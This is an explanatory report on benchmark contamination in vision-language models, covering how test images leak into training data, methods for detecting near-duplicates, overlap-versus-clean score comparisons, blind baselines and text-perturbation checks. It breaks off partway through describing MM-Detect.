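# Could benchmark contamination explain how vision-language models score on obscure visual recognition tasks?

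## What counts as contamination in a visual recognition test

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and either matches the two or answers in text. A visual recognition test for VLMs is a set of items, each with an image, a question such as "What is the species of this bird?" and the correct answer. The score is the share of items that the model gets right. People usually take it as a forecast of how the model will do on images it has never processed.

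The forecast holds only if the test items stayed out of the model's training data, and there is good reason to doubt that they did, because developers collect training images from the public web and test builders often do too. Contamination means that the training data include test items, or test images with their answers, so the score no longer measures performance on unseen cases. People especially suspect it in niche tasks, meaning recognition tasks whose subjects are rare on the web or known to few people. A model that names an obscure bird from a blurry photo has sometimes trained on that very photo. But "it was in the training data" can describe several different situations, including some that are ordinary learning.

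### How a VLM is built, and where test material can enter

The simplest VLMs only match images with text. Developers train an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers) together with a text encoder on pairs of images and captions, until a picture and its caption get similar numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. To identify a bird, it compares the photo with every species name on a list and picks the closest match.

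VLMs that answer in text usually attach an encoder like this to a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's model-building team Qwen, describes a typical design, in which a small network converts the output of an existing encoder called SigLIP-2 into something the language model can use. But one of the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no image encoder and feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly into the language model.

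Training runs in stages, each with its own data. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the larger of two models first trained on 27 trillion tokens of pure text (tokens are the word fragments and image pieces that a model processes), then on 3 trillion tokens that mixed in images, video and audio. Its image encoder had already been trained separately. These long early stages are called pretraining. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts.

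Test material can enter at any of these points. The text of a question can appear in the pure-text data, and a test photo with its caption can appear in the encoder's data or in the mixed data. A complete item can appear in instruction tuning as a practice question. It could also be used as a reinforcement learning task, since a grader can easily check a species name.

Contamination is hard to check for when it comes through the vision encoder or the language model. A developer who reuses someone else's encoder inherits whatever it learned from its training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Language models pose the same problem. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a report from a company that curates training data, describes a filter for test items but acknowledges that the filter cannot remove what the language model memorised earlier. Training cutoff dates are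 only a limited help. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, but such a cutoff usually leaves out later training stages, which can use newer data. The risk therefore remains whenever a test came out before the model did, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) argues about a physics test.

### Two formal definitions

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, split contamination by the kind of data it arrives in. They write a test item as a text input x, an image i and an answer y. Unimodal contamination means that x, or x together with y, appears in the text-only training data. Cross-modal contamination means that x and i, with or without y, appear in the multimodal training data. (Their detection method, MM-Detect, comes up in a later section.)

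This definition works well for a science quiz, where each question has its own wording. It fits naming tasks badly because x is the same for every item, so finding "What is the species of this bird?" somewhere in a trillion words of text is not evidence of contamination. Seeing the photo with the species name (i with y) would reveal the answer, but neither half of the definition, taken literally, lists that pair.

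The other definition, from Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, measures an item's degree of contamination as the number of copies in the training data multiplied by the number of training passes over that data. They assume, following earlier work on memorisation, that a higher degree makes memorisation more likely, though not in proportion. They also note that developers rarely fine-tune VLMs for more than three passes and often use only one, so a high degree at that stage has to come mostly from copies. The formula counts only exact matches, so a cropped version of a photo adds nothing to the total, even though a model may well learn the same thing from it.

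### One photograph, five kinds of exposure

Suppose a birdwatcher in Taiwan photographs a fairy pitta, a rare forest bird, and uploads the picture to iNaturalist, a public site where people post photos of wild organisms and help each other identify them. Once at least two-thirds of the identifications agree on a species, the site marks the observation "research grade", and the photo and the name then appear together on a public page. Later, a researcher picks the photo for a test. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built this way, with 31,885 answerable photos of 3,442 bird species.

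What might a model's training data have contained? The table runs from the strongest exposure to the weakest.

| Kind of exposure | In the training data | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | The photo, the test question and "fairy pitta" | Yes |
| Labelled image | The photo with a caption that includes "fairy pitta" | Yes |
| Unlabelled image | The photo with the text "Morning walk, Taiwan" | No, but close to the line |
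| Source overlap | Other photos from iNaturalist or the same birdwatcher | No, but it can inflate the score |
| Concept exposure | Other people's fairy pittas, or a field guide's description | No, this is ordinary learning |

In a naming task, the top two rows differ little. The question adds almost nothing, so the original iNaturalist page is nearly as useful to a model as a leaked copy of the test. Filters designed for other kinds of test can miss such pages. DatologyAI's standard rule removes a training example only if its image closely matches a test image and it also contains at least 80% of the short word sequences in the test's question and answer. "What is the species of this bird? Fairy pitta" has nine words, and for a text that short the rule counts three-word sequences, of which there are seven. A training caption that reads "Fairy pitta, Taiwan, May" contains none of them, so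 the rule keeps the example even if its image is identical to the test image. For tests whose text is of no use for matching, DatologyAI makes an exception and compares only the images, which is what a naming test would need.

The effect of having seen a test image in training seems to depend on the label that came with it. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) looked for near-identical images in the training and validation parts of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They tested ordinary image classifiers, not VLMs. A classifier that scored 80% overall got 96% right where the near-identical training image had the same label as the test image, and 31% where the labels differed. So the exposure helped when it came with the right answer and apparently hurt when it came with a wrong one. Some of that drop is probably because pictures that end up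 with two different labels are often ambiguous to begin with.

Unlabelled exposure is much more common than exposure to the full item, at least for popular tests. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three well-known tests with three public training sets. The highest overlap was 84% when only the images had to match and 33% when the question and answer did too. Researchers disagree about whether the image alone should count. Ramos and colleagues call it leakage, while DatologyAI regards the same image with a different question and answer as legitimate training data. For naming tasks, DatologyAI's view seems right as long as the text leaves out the name, because a model trained on the photo with the caption "Morning walk, Taiwan" has had no chance to connect it with the name "pitta".

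However, a photo that is unlabelled on the web can be labelled by the time a model trains on it. Qwen assembled training data around named things, including animals, plants and landmarks, and replaced sparse captions with longer ones that a language model wrote to identify the main subject.

Source overlap is easiest to see in medicine. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched a training collection of 1.85 million figures from medical papers for the images in a radiology test called SLAKE. With one image encoder, 19.8% of the test images had an extremely close match; with a stricter one, 4.2% did. They then inspected the 20 matches from the stricter search. With at most one doubtful exception, these showed the same type of scan, from the same angle, of different patients. As far as anyone could tell, no test image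 had leaked, and the matches arose because the test and the training collection contained very similar images.

This kind of resemblance can still raise a score. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied tests built on microscope scans of tissue, and distinguished scans that share a patient from scans that share only a hospital. In one dataset, the training and test sets had no patients in common, but every test patient came from a hospital that was also in the training set. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can pick up on those differences instead of the disease. Similarly, if the fairy pitta were the only bird photographed on a particular mossy perch, a model could learn to identify the bird by the perch.

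Concept exposure, at the bottom of the table, means that the model was trained on other pictures of the species, or on text about it, and learned what it looks like. The test is meant to measure this knowledge.

Task training does not fit on this scale because it concerns the skill, not the particular bird. A developer might remove every test photo and then train a model on a million other labelled bird photos. The model would get better at identifying birds and score higher on bird tests, but those scores would be a poor guide to how well it identifies mosses or old cameras. After DatologyAI filtered out test items, its new training mix raised average scores by 15.4 points on 11 tests whose formats had shaped the mix, and by 7.2 points on nine other tests. Most of the gain on the 11 targeted tests came from four that involve locating objects in a picture. The other seven gained an average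 of 4.8 points, less than the untargeted tests. Targeted training can therefore help a lot with one kind of task and hardly at all with another.

### The species or the photograph

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem even if that answer appeared nowhere in its training, but it can't work out the name "fairy pitta" from how the bird looks. A model that produces the name unprompted must have learned it from training data. Multiple-choice tests are a partial exception, since the name is on the page and the model can guess or eliminate options. Exposure to the concept is therefore a precondition for success, and the bird will have been in the training data for nearly every correct answer.

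If a model can identify a fairy pitta in a photo that was never in any training set, it has learned to recognise the species. Memorisation means retaining information about a particular training example beyond what general patterns would supply, as when the model can identify the bird only in the test photo.

Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data, which is different from memorisation by the model, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A test photo can appear once among billions in training and leave no usable trace in the model. A photo of a bird can also be in the training data of a model that would have recognised the bird anyway, so the test is contaminated but the score is still about right.

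All the photos Lawrence and colleagues used were on an open website with the answers beside them, yet GPT-5 named 10.4% of the species correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The result shows that photos can be publicly available without being memorised. It doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how many of the photos those two models trained on.

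Wrong answers can also indicate what a model learned. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested small VLMs on animals and found two patterns of error. The models got only 3.1% right on the mule deer but kept naming a close relative, which suggests that they recognized the general kind of animal. They got 17.1% right on the aardvark, which has no close lookalike, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals, so they seem to have barely learned that species.

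### Why niche tasks sharpen the problem

When few pictures of a thing exist, the test photos can make up a sizeable share of the photos a model learns from. If a training set has 20 photos of fairy pittas and five are also in the test, a quarter of the model's visual evidence about the species is test material, and separating knowledge from memorisation becomes hard even in principle. Five test photos among half a million pigeon photos make no practical difference to what the model learns.

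The few pictures of obscure subjects tend to come from one place. Lawrence and colleagues found that the training set of BioCLIP-2, a matching model for biology, contained 57% of their answerable photos, and they left that model out of their comparison. The overlap is more extreme for tissue scans, where nearly everyone relies on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Zhang and colleagues found a test in which every patient also appeared in another group's training set.

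Niche tests are also often small. Five memorised photos that the model would otherwise have got wrong would add ten percentage points to its score on a 50-item test, but less than 0.02 percentage points on a test the size of RealBirdID.

There are also reasons to worry less about obscure tests. People re-upload popular tests, fold them into larger datasets and model training data on them, but they may not have done this with an obscure one. When DatologyAI searched about ten million examples made for training VLMs for items from 62 tests, it flagged 0.19% of them, mostly for tests that share image sources with common training datasets, and next to nothing for tests with distinctive images. A search of the whole web could give different results. Developers also have little reason to prepare models for a test they have never heard of.

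Developers also have no reason to filter out an obscure test. Google DeepMind says it filters benchmarks out of Gemma 4's training data but doesn't name them, and an obscure set of bird photos is unlikely to be on any developer's list. If a crawler picked up the fairy pitta's page, the page is probably still in the data. A leaked copy of a whole item from an obscure test is rather unlikely, so the contamination to look for is the labelled image, crawled directly from the site where the test got it.

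## Tracing the test images and searching the training data for them

The most direct check for contamination is to look for the test images in the training data. It has four steps: record where each image came from, search the training data for copies, look at the matches, and compare the model's scores on items with and without copies. Many developers keep their training data secret, which rules out the last three steps, but anyone who has the test can do the first.

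### Recording where each image came from

The record for each test image should include its web address, the date it first went online and the text beside it. For the fairy pitta photo, these are the iNaturalist page, the upload date and the species name. The birdwatcher may also have posted the photo on a blog with the caption "Morning walk, Taiwan". A reverse image search, which uses a picture instead of words as the query, can find such copies.

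The record already limits how much contamination could explain. Suppose that 60 photos in a 100-item test appeared online next to the species name, 25 appeared without it, and 15 never appeared online. Exposure to labelled images could then have affected at most 60 items. If 20 of those 60 went online after the model's release, the limit falls to 40. The release date is safer to use than the developer's stated cutoff date.

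### Finding copies in a training dataset

A large training dataset holds hundreds of millions of images, so software has to search it for near-duplicates. These are copies of an image that differ only by resizing, cropping, compression or similar edits.

The simplest tool is a file hash, a short code that depends on a file's exact contents. Identical files have the same hash, but saving a photo again at lower quality changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash encodes the coarse pattern of light and dark, so it can usually still match an image after compression or resizing. According to *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, mirror flips, large crops, colour changes, watermarks and new backgrounds can still prevent a match.

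Image encoders are less affected by such edits. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the software compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for less similar images. The software finds the most similar training image for each test image and reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

Encoders differ in which kinds of edited copies they detect well. Ramos and colleagues searched for edited copies of 5,000 photos. CLIP's encoder did well on crops, mirror flips and resized images. DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions, did better on changed colours but worse on crops and rotations. *DataComp* (2023), a project on building training datasets, compared CLIP's encoder with one trained specifically to spot edited copies. At settings that caught most copies, CLIP's encoder flagged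 more than twice as much data for removal as the specialised one.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more copies. At a threshold of 0.95, Ramos and colleagues found every unedited copy but only 16% of the edited ones. Some of the edits were harsh, such as inverted colours and 45-degree rotations, so the share for ordinary web copies is probably higher. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) also uses 0.95, with a copy-detection encoder called SSCD. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above the threshold, and some matching hand drawings scored just below it.

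One way around this is to search loosely and then check each candidate strictly. *MoLE* (2026) computes embeddings for the whole image and for five crops of it, and retrieves the 20 closest test images for each. It then checks whether at least ten small visual details line up geometrically between the two pictures. A cropped copy of the fairy pitta photo should pass this check because the leaves and feathers keep their relative positions, while another photo of the same bird should fail.

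Someone still has to look at the matches, especially in specialised fields where different images look alike. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test built on microscope images, compared its 4,428 images with about 328,000 training images. A single perceptual hash flagged 606 test images, but only eight passed a stricter check, and none was an exact copy. *CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from tissue images, found no near-duplicates among 228,899 public images. Looser rules flagged 120 test images, but visual inspection showed different tissue every time, much as Xu and colleagues found with their radiology matches. But the *CaseScope* search compared whole images, so it would have missed a test image cropped from a larger published figure.

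Real overlap in a niche field can also be very high. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a model for Vietnamese captions, checked the KTVIC captioning test against the model's training set and found that 401 of the 558 test images (72%) had near-duplicates there. Removing those 401 left 157 images to test on.

### Comparing scores on overlapping and clean items

Finding copies does not show that they helped the model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, is the best-known attempt to measure whether they did, and one of the oldest. The researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training pairs for images from 35 test datasets. They had decided against removing copies before training because that would have required knowing every future test in advance.

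For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, looked at the closest matches and set a threshold by hand. They then split the test into overlapping and clean items and scored CLIP on each part. They estimated how much the overlap inflated accuracy by subtracting the accuracy on the clean items from the accuracy on all items.

Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected overlap, mostly because their images were synthetic, too specialised to be posted as ordinary web pictures, or newer than the training data. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts were statistically significant after a correction for the number of datasets.

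The two datasets with the most overlap both test obscure visual recognition. Birdsnap, a test of identifying bird species, had an overlap of 12.1% and the largest inflation, 0.6 points. Country211, a test of identifying the country where a photo was taken, had an overlap of 21.5% because CLIP had trained on part of the Flickr collection its photos come from, but its inflation was only 0.2 points.

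A little arithmetic turns these figures into something more telling. If *p* is the share of items that overlap, then

accuracy on all items = *p* × accuracy on overlap + (1 − *p*) × accuracy on clean.

Subtracting the accuracy on clean items from both sides gives

inflation = *p* × (accuracy on overlap − accuracy on clean).

For Birdsnap, the gap between overlapping and clean items was therefore about 0.6 / 0.121, or 5 points. For Country211, it was about 0.2 / 0.215, or 0.9 points. Because the inflation figures are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.4 points for Birdsnap and from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Country211. Having trained on a test photo was associated with a noticeable advantage for birds and hardly any for countries.

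Radford and colleagues read the training captions of the duplicated Country211 photos and found that they often did not mention the location, which they suggest could explain the result. The model would then have seen most of these photos without their labels. The paper doesn't report a similar check for Birdsnap. Captions of bird photos may name the species more often, which would fit the larger gap, but this is a guess.

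The formula also shows why a small inflation figure for a popular test doesn't mean that inflation is small for a niche one. BioCLIP-2's training set contained 57% of the answerable photos in the bird test RealBirdID. With that much overlap, a gap of 5 points would add 2.9 points to the score, and a gap of 20 points would add 11.4.

#### What can go wrong with the comparison

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images. Missed copies end up in the clean group and raise its score, which makes the inflation look smaller. Suppose that 20% of the test items overlap with the training data and that the model gets 70% of these right, against 50% of the rest. Its overall score is 54%, so the overlap inflates it by 4 points. If the detector finds only half of the copies, the "clean" group's accuracy rises to 52.2% and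 the estimated inflation falls to 1.8 points.

The other weakness is that the two groups can differ in difficulty. In Kinetics-700, a dataset of video clips, many of the supposed duplicates were black frames from scene transitions. CLIP's accuracy was about 20% lower on the overlapping items, for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Less obvious differences could hide a real effect or create a false one. For example, widely copied photos may show their subject unusually clearly, and a model would then do better on them even if it hadn't trained on them.

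Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, call the CLIP analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images resemble the rest of the test. They removed test images that closely matched the Flickr collection and scored CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a set of ordinary photos, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose photos have artificially altered textures. They conclude that overlap had helped with the ordinary photos. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own method, which makes the same comparison between all items and clean ones. The photos they removed could have been easier than the rest. They also searched only part of CLIP's training data, because OpenAI has not released the rest.

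Niche tests are often small, which makes the effect of overlap hard to detect. Suppose 12 items on a 100-item test overlap with the training data, and a model gets 8 of those 12 right (67%) and 44 of the other 88 (50%). The 17-point gap looks large, and it raises the overall score by 2 points, to 52%. But a model with no advantage on the overlapping items, and so a 50% chance on each, would still get at least 8 of the 12 right about 19% of the time. Radford and colleagues used this kind of calculation for their significance tests, and here it would not show whether the overlap helped the model.

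#### Identical and near-identical images

Outsiders have since repeated the exercise on open training datasets. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned web images. They distinguish hard leakage, where the test and training images are identical (a similarity of at least 0.98), from soft leakage, where they are nearly identical (0.95 to 0.98). Soft-leakage pairs often showed the same person or object in a different pose, so the category includes what this report calls source overlap as well as true near-duplicates.

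Hard leakage into LAION affected up to about 3% of a test's images, and soft leakage affected 1.1% to 7.9%. The combined rate ranged from 1.8% for Flickr30k to 10.7% for OpenImages. These rates cover images only, regardless of their captions.

They then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on 50,000 ImageNet photos. It classified 67.7% of the 2,281 photos with an identical or nearly identical match correctly, and 53.5% of the others. Multiplying the 14.1-point gap by the 4.6% overlap gives an inflation of 0.6 points, the same as for Birdsnap.

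| Test and model | Overlapping items | Accuracy gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, CLIP | 12.1% | about 5 points | 0.6 points |
| Country211, CLIP | 21.5% | about 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| ImageNet, OpenCLIP | 4.6% | 14.1 points | 0.6 points |

Ramos and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that the model benefited from the leaked images, but their results for identical copies make this less certain. On the 271 photos with an identical copy in LAION, OpenCLIP scored only 60.2%, about 6 points above the rest. If memorisation explained the whole 14-point gap, identical copies should help at least as much as nearly identical ones. This weakly suggests that the photos with close matches were partly just easier, though with 271 photos the margin of error is about 6 points either way. In another task, picking the right caption for a Flickr30k photo from 31,783 candidates, identical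 copies came with a gain of about 10 points and nearly identical ones with about 2, which is the expected order.

### Retraining without the similar images

To separate memorisation from difficulty, researchers can retrain the same model without copies of the test images and test it on the same items. This is expensive, but Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did it in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using a version of LAION thinned to about 200 million images. They added ImageNet's training photos and measured accuracy on six tests related to ImageNet.

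One of these, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of 50,889 drawings of everyday objects and animals. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of them. The model's accuracy rose steadily with a sketch's similarity to the training data, from 35% for sketches with no close counterpart there to as much as 69% for those with duplicates. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that much of CLIP's skill with sketches came from training on the test images.

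To find out, they measured how similar each test sketch was to the closest ImageNet training photo, then deleted every image in the model's training data that was more similar to the sketch than that photo was. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four tests, it removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test by less than 0.4 points.

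So the similar images accounted for about 5 of the 50 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Contamination in the strict sense probably accounted for less, because most of the deleted images were similar drawings rather than copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet photos that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photos would get about 14% of the sketches right. The retrained CLIP still scored 30 points higher.

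This is the best evidence against the idea that high scores mostly reflect leaked test images, but it concerns common objects. Millions of other pictures of dogs and chairs, including drawings, remained in the training data. A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed all drawings and other renditions and trained CLIP on 57 million natural images. That model did much worse on renditions. Apparently CLIP needed some drawings in its training data, though not the ones closest to the test images.

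If the training data contained 20 photos of the fairy pitta, the deletion rule might remove all of them. Accuracy would then drop because the model had lost its knowledge of the species, and the drop would not be evidence of memorisation. An experiment on rare subjects would have to delete only the copies of test photos and keep the other pictures of the same species. In the earlier example of 20 photos with five in the test, that would leave 15 to learn from.

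Wiedmann and colleagues also retrained models and found larger effects. They worked with the question-and-answer datasets that developers use to teach VLMs, and removed training images that matched images from 66 public tests. In three popular open datasets they flagged between 2.2% and 3.1% of the images, and after retraining the average score on 11 tests fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. In their own dataset they flagged 1.0%, and the score fell by 1.6 points. (These are shares of the training images, so they can't go into the formula above, which needs the share of test items.)

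The drop was probably larger because such datasets pair an image with questions and answers, some of which may be close to those in the test, whereas a web caption often has nothing to do with the test question. But the removal also took out legitimate training material, including false matches such as the template charts, so the drop probably overstates the effect of contamination. Wiedmann and colleagues decided that a match does not prove contamination and released their dataset with the flagged images still in it, so developers who use it have to remove them themselves.

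### When the training data is secret

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can search a public collection instead. If the fairy pitta photo is in LAION-400M with its name in the caption, a web crawler has already found it, and a commercial developer's crawler could have found it too. A failed search is weaker evidence, since LAION-400M dates from 2021 and covers a small part of the web. Some collections are also unsuitable for checking popular tests. *DataComp* flagged about 2.8% of its downloaded images as near-duplicates of its test images and removed them, so a search there for one of those tests would find little.

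Wang and colleagues used Google Images as another stand-in. When they searched with photos from ImageNetV2, they found very similar or identical pictures online. A developer could therefore have collected the images, but the search doesn't show whether any did.

The remaining source is developers' own reports of removing test images. Besides missing obscure tests, as noted earlier, their filters may cover only some of the training data. *Flamingo* (2022), a report on an early VLM from DeepMind, describes the filtering in unusual detail. The developers removed near-duplicates of images from six tests, including ImageNet, from their captioned training images, but not near-duplicates from three other tests, which they ran only after training. They also left a large dataset of whole web pages unfiltered because they thought such pages were unlikely to contain test images. That assumption would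 be wrong for a bird test built from iNaturalist, since every photo in it comes from a web page.

More recent reports also describe filters with gaps. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that uses perceptual hashes to discard any training example with an image that matches a test image. In one open dataset, the filter found 3,459 examples that duplicated images from MMBench, a popular general test. The report lists such counts for six well-known tests, none of which is a niche recognition task.

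When DatologyAI compares images alone, it requires a similarity of at least 0.995 between DINOv2 embeddings to count a match. This high threshold avoids throwing out good training data, but it probably misses many edited copies. In the experiment by Ramos and colleagues, a threshold of 0.98 with CLIP's encoder caught only 8% of edited copies, and DINOv2 was the weaker of the two encoders on crops. If a website had cropped the fairy pitta photo to fit its page, the cropped version would probably have stayed in the training data, along with the name in its caption. Text filters have a similar weakness. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that published filtering methods removed few of the reworded test questions in training data.

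## Checking whether the model needs the picture at all

Even when the training data is secret, anyone can still test the model. The easiest test is to ask every question again without the pictures, which gives a score called the blind baseline. If that score is well above chance, some of the model's answers don't depend on the images.

### Working out a blind baseline

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 bird photos, each with four species names to choose from, and gets 70 right with the photos and 40 without them. Random guessing would average 25 and reach 40 less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is not a reasonable explanation for the score without photos.

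Always giving the most common answer can beat random guessing. If option B is correct for 32 of the 100 items, a model that always picks B scores 32, which leaves only 8 points of the blind score to explain. This baseline can be very high. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photo geolocation in South Korea, included 270 Street View images of Seoul. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, placed 97% of them within 20 kilometres of the right spot, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro placed only 78%. This is probably because small models tend to answer "Seoul" for photos taken anywhere in Korea.

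Some of the 40 blind answers will still be lucky. If the model knows *k* answers and guesses the rest at one in four, then

score = *k* + (100 − *k*) / 4.

A score of 40 gives *k* = 20, and a score of 70 gives *k* = 60. So the model could answer about 20 items from the text alone and needed the picture for about 40 more.

For open-ended naming, the blind score should be close to zero. If a test has one photo each of 100 species and asks only "What is the species of this bird?", no fixed answer can get more than one item right. But a score of zero doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that memorised the fairy pitta photo with its name still needs the photo to produce the name. The blind baseline can detect leaked text, but it can't detect whether the model was trained on the labelled images, which is the more likely problem in a niche naming test.

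The wording of the prompt also affects blind scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three tests with the images removed. The model scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores. The blind test is therefore worth running twice, once with the normal prompt and once with a prompt that tells the model the image is missing.

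Across six popular tests, four leading models from 2025 kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without any images. That ratio includes lucky guesses. On the bird test above, pure guessing would achieve 36% of the normal score (25 out of 70).

### Guessable questions, known facts and leaked items

A high blind score has three possible causes, and only one of them is contamination.

Some questions can be guessed from their text without the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found one that asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle". A bird test might mention Taiwan in the question and offer only one species that lives there.

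Other questions are about facts that a model can learn from ordinary text. For example, a model doesn't need a map of the United States to answer "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model may also be able to answer without the picture because it trained on the question and its answer, which is a leak.

Chen and colleagues try to isolate leaks that happened while a model was learning to use images. Most VLMs contain a language model that existed before any image training, and it should be able to guess and recall facts about as well as the VLM can. They therefore compare three scores:

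- multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images
- multi-modal leakage = score without images − score of the original language model (or zero, if that is negative)

The vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and 43.6% with the images removed, so the images added only 1.2 points. Its original language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. The leakage is the 17.9-point difference between Mixtral's score and Sphinx-X-MoE's score without images.

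However, language models often refuse to answer questions about a missing picture, or answer in the wrong format, which lowers their scores and inflates the measured leakage. With two worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. The problem is even clearer on MMStar, a test that Chen and colleagues built from questions that few language models could answer blind. The highest leakage there was 17.6 points, for Monkey-Chat. But Monkey-Chat's blind score was 24.8%, barely above chance at 24.6%, and the gap arose because its original language model scored only 7.2%. If the language model's score were raised to chance, the leakage would be 0.2 points.

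Even a sound leakage figure doesn't prove that test items leaked, because task training on similar questions could raise a blind score too.

Some researchers go further and delete every item that a model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed any item that at least one of three models got right this way, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test. But if three models guessed independently among five options, this filter would remove about 49% of the items by chance (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Presumably the filter left many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. A niche test with 100 items would have too few left after such filtering, so it is better to keep them all and report scores with and without images.

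### Training a text-only model on the test

A blind test shows what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the test itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a test into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every part. The model never trains on a question it is scored on, so any improvement must come from patterns that run through the test.

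| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and similar questions) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two tests with large gains use question templates, and their answers are lopsided. The answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they are an option. A bird test could have a similar flaw if the correct answer were always a rare species and its builder always added three common ones as wrong answers. A model could then learn to pick the rare name without knowing anything about birds.

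MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions right without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Leaked questions would also produce a high score without images and a small gain, so their method can't distinguish leakage from pretraining knowledge.

The researchers have released a repaired version of only one test, VSI-Bench. Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions. For a VLM that had trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with it fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. As a control, they also removed 100 questions from MMMU, and the effect was no different from random removal.

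The full procedure takes 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one high-end graphics processor. On a 100-item test, it would leave only 80 items to train on, which is probably too few. Counting how often each option letter and each name is correct would catch the simplest patterns. Neither approach can detect a leak that involves the pictures, because neither uses them.

### MM-Detect: keeping the picture and changing the text

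MM-Detect, Song and colleagues' method, instead keeps the picture and alters the text. The theory is that a model that memorised an item will do worse when the text no longer matches the version it memorised.

For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the options so that the correct answer moves to a new position, and asks again. For captioned images, it works as follows:

1. Translate the caption into Chinese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording.
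2. Blank out one noun, verb or adjective in the original caption, and one in the new version.
3. Give the model the picture with each caption in turn and ask for the missing word.

In both cases, the main result is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it. A clearly negative number suggests contamination. A second measure is the share of items that the model got right before the change and wrong after it.

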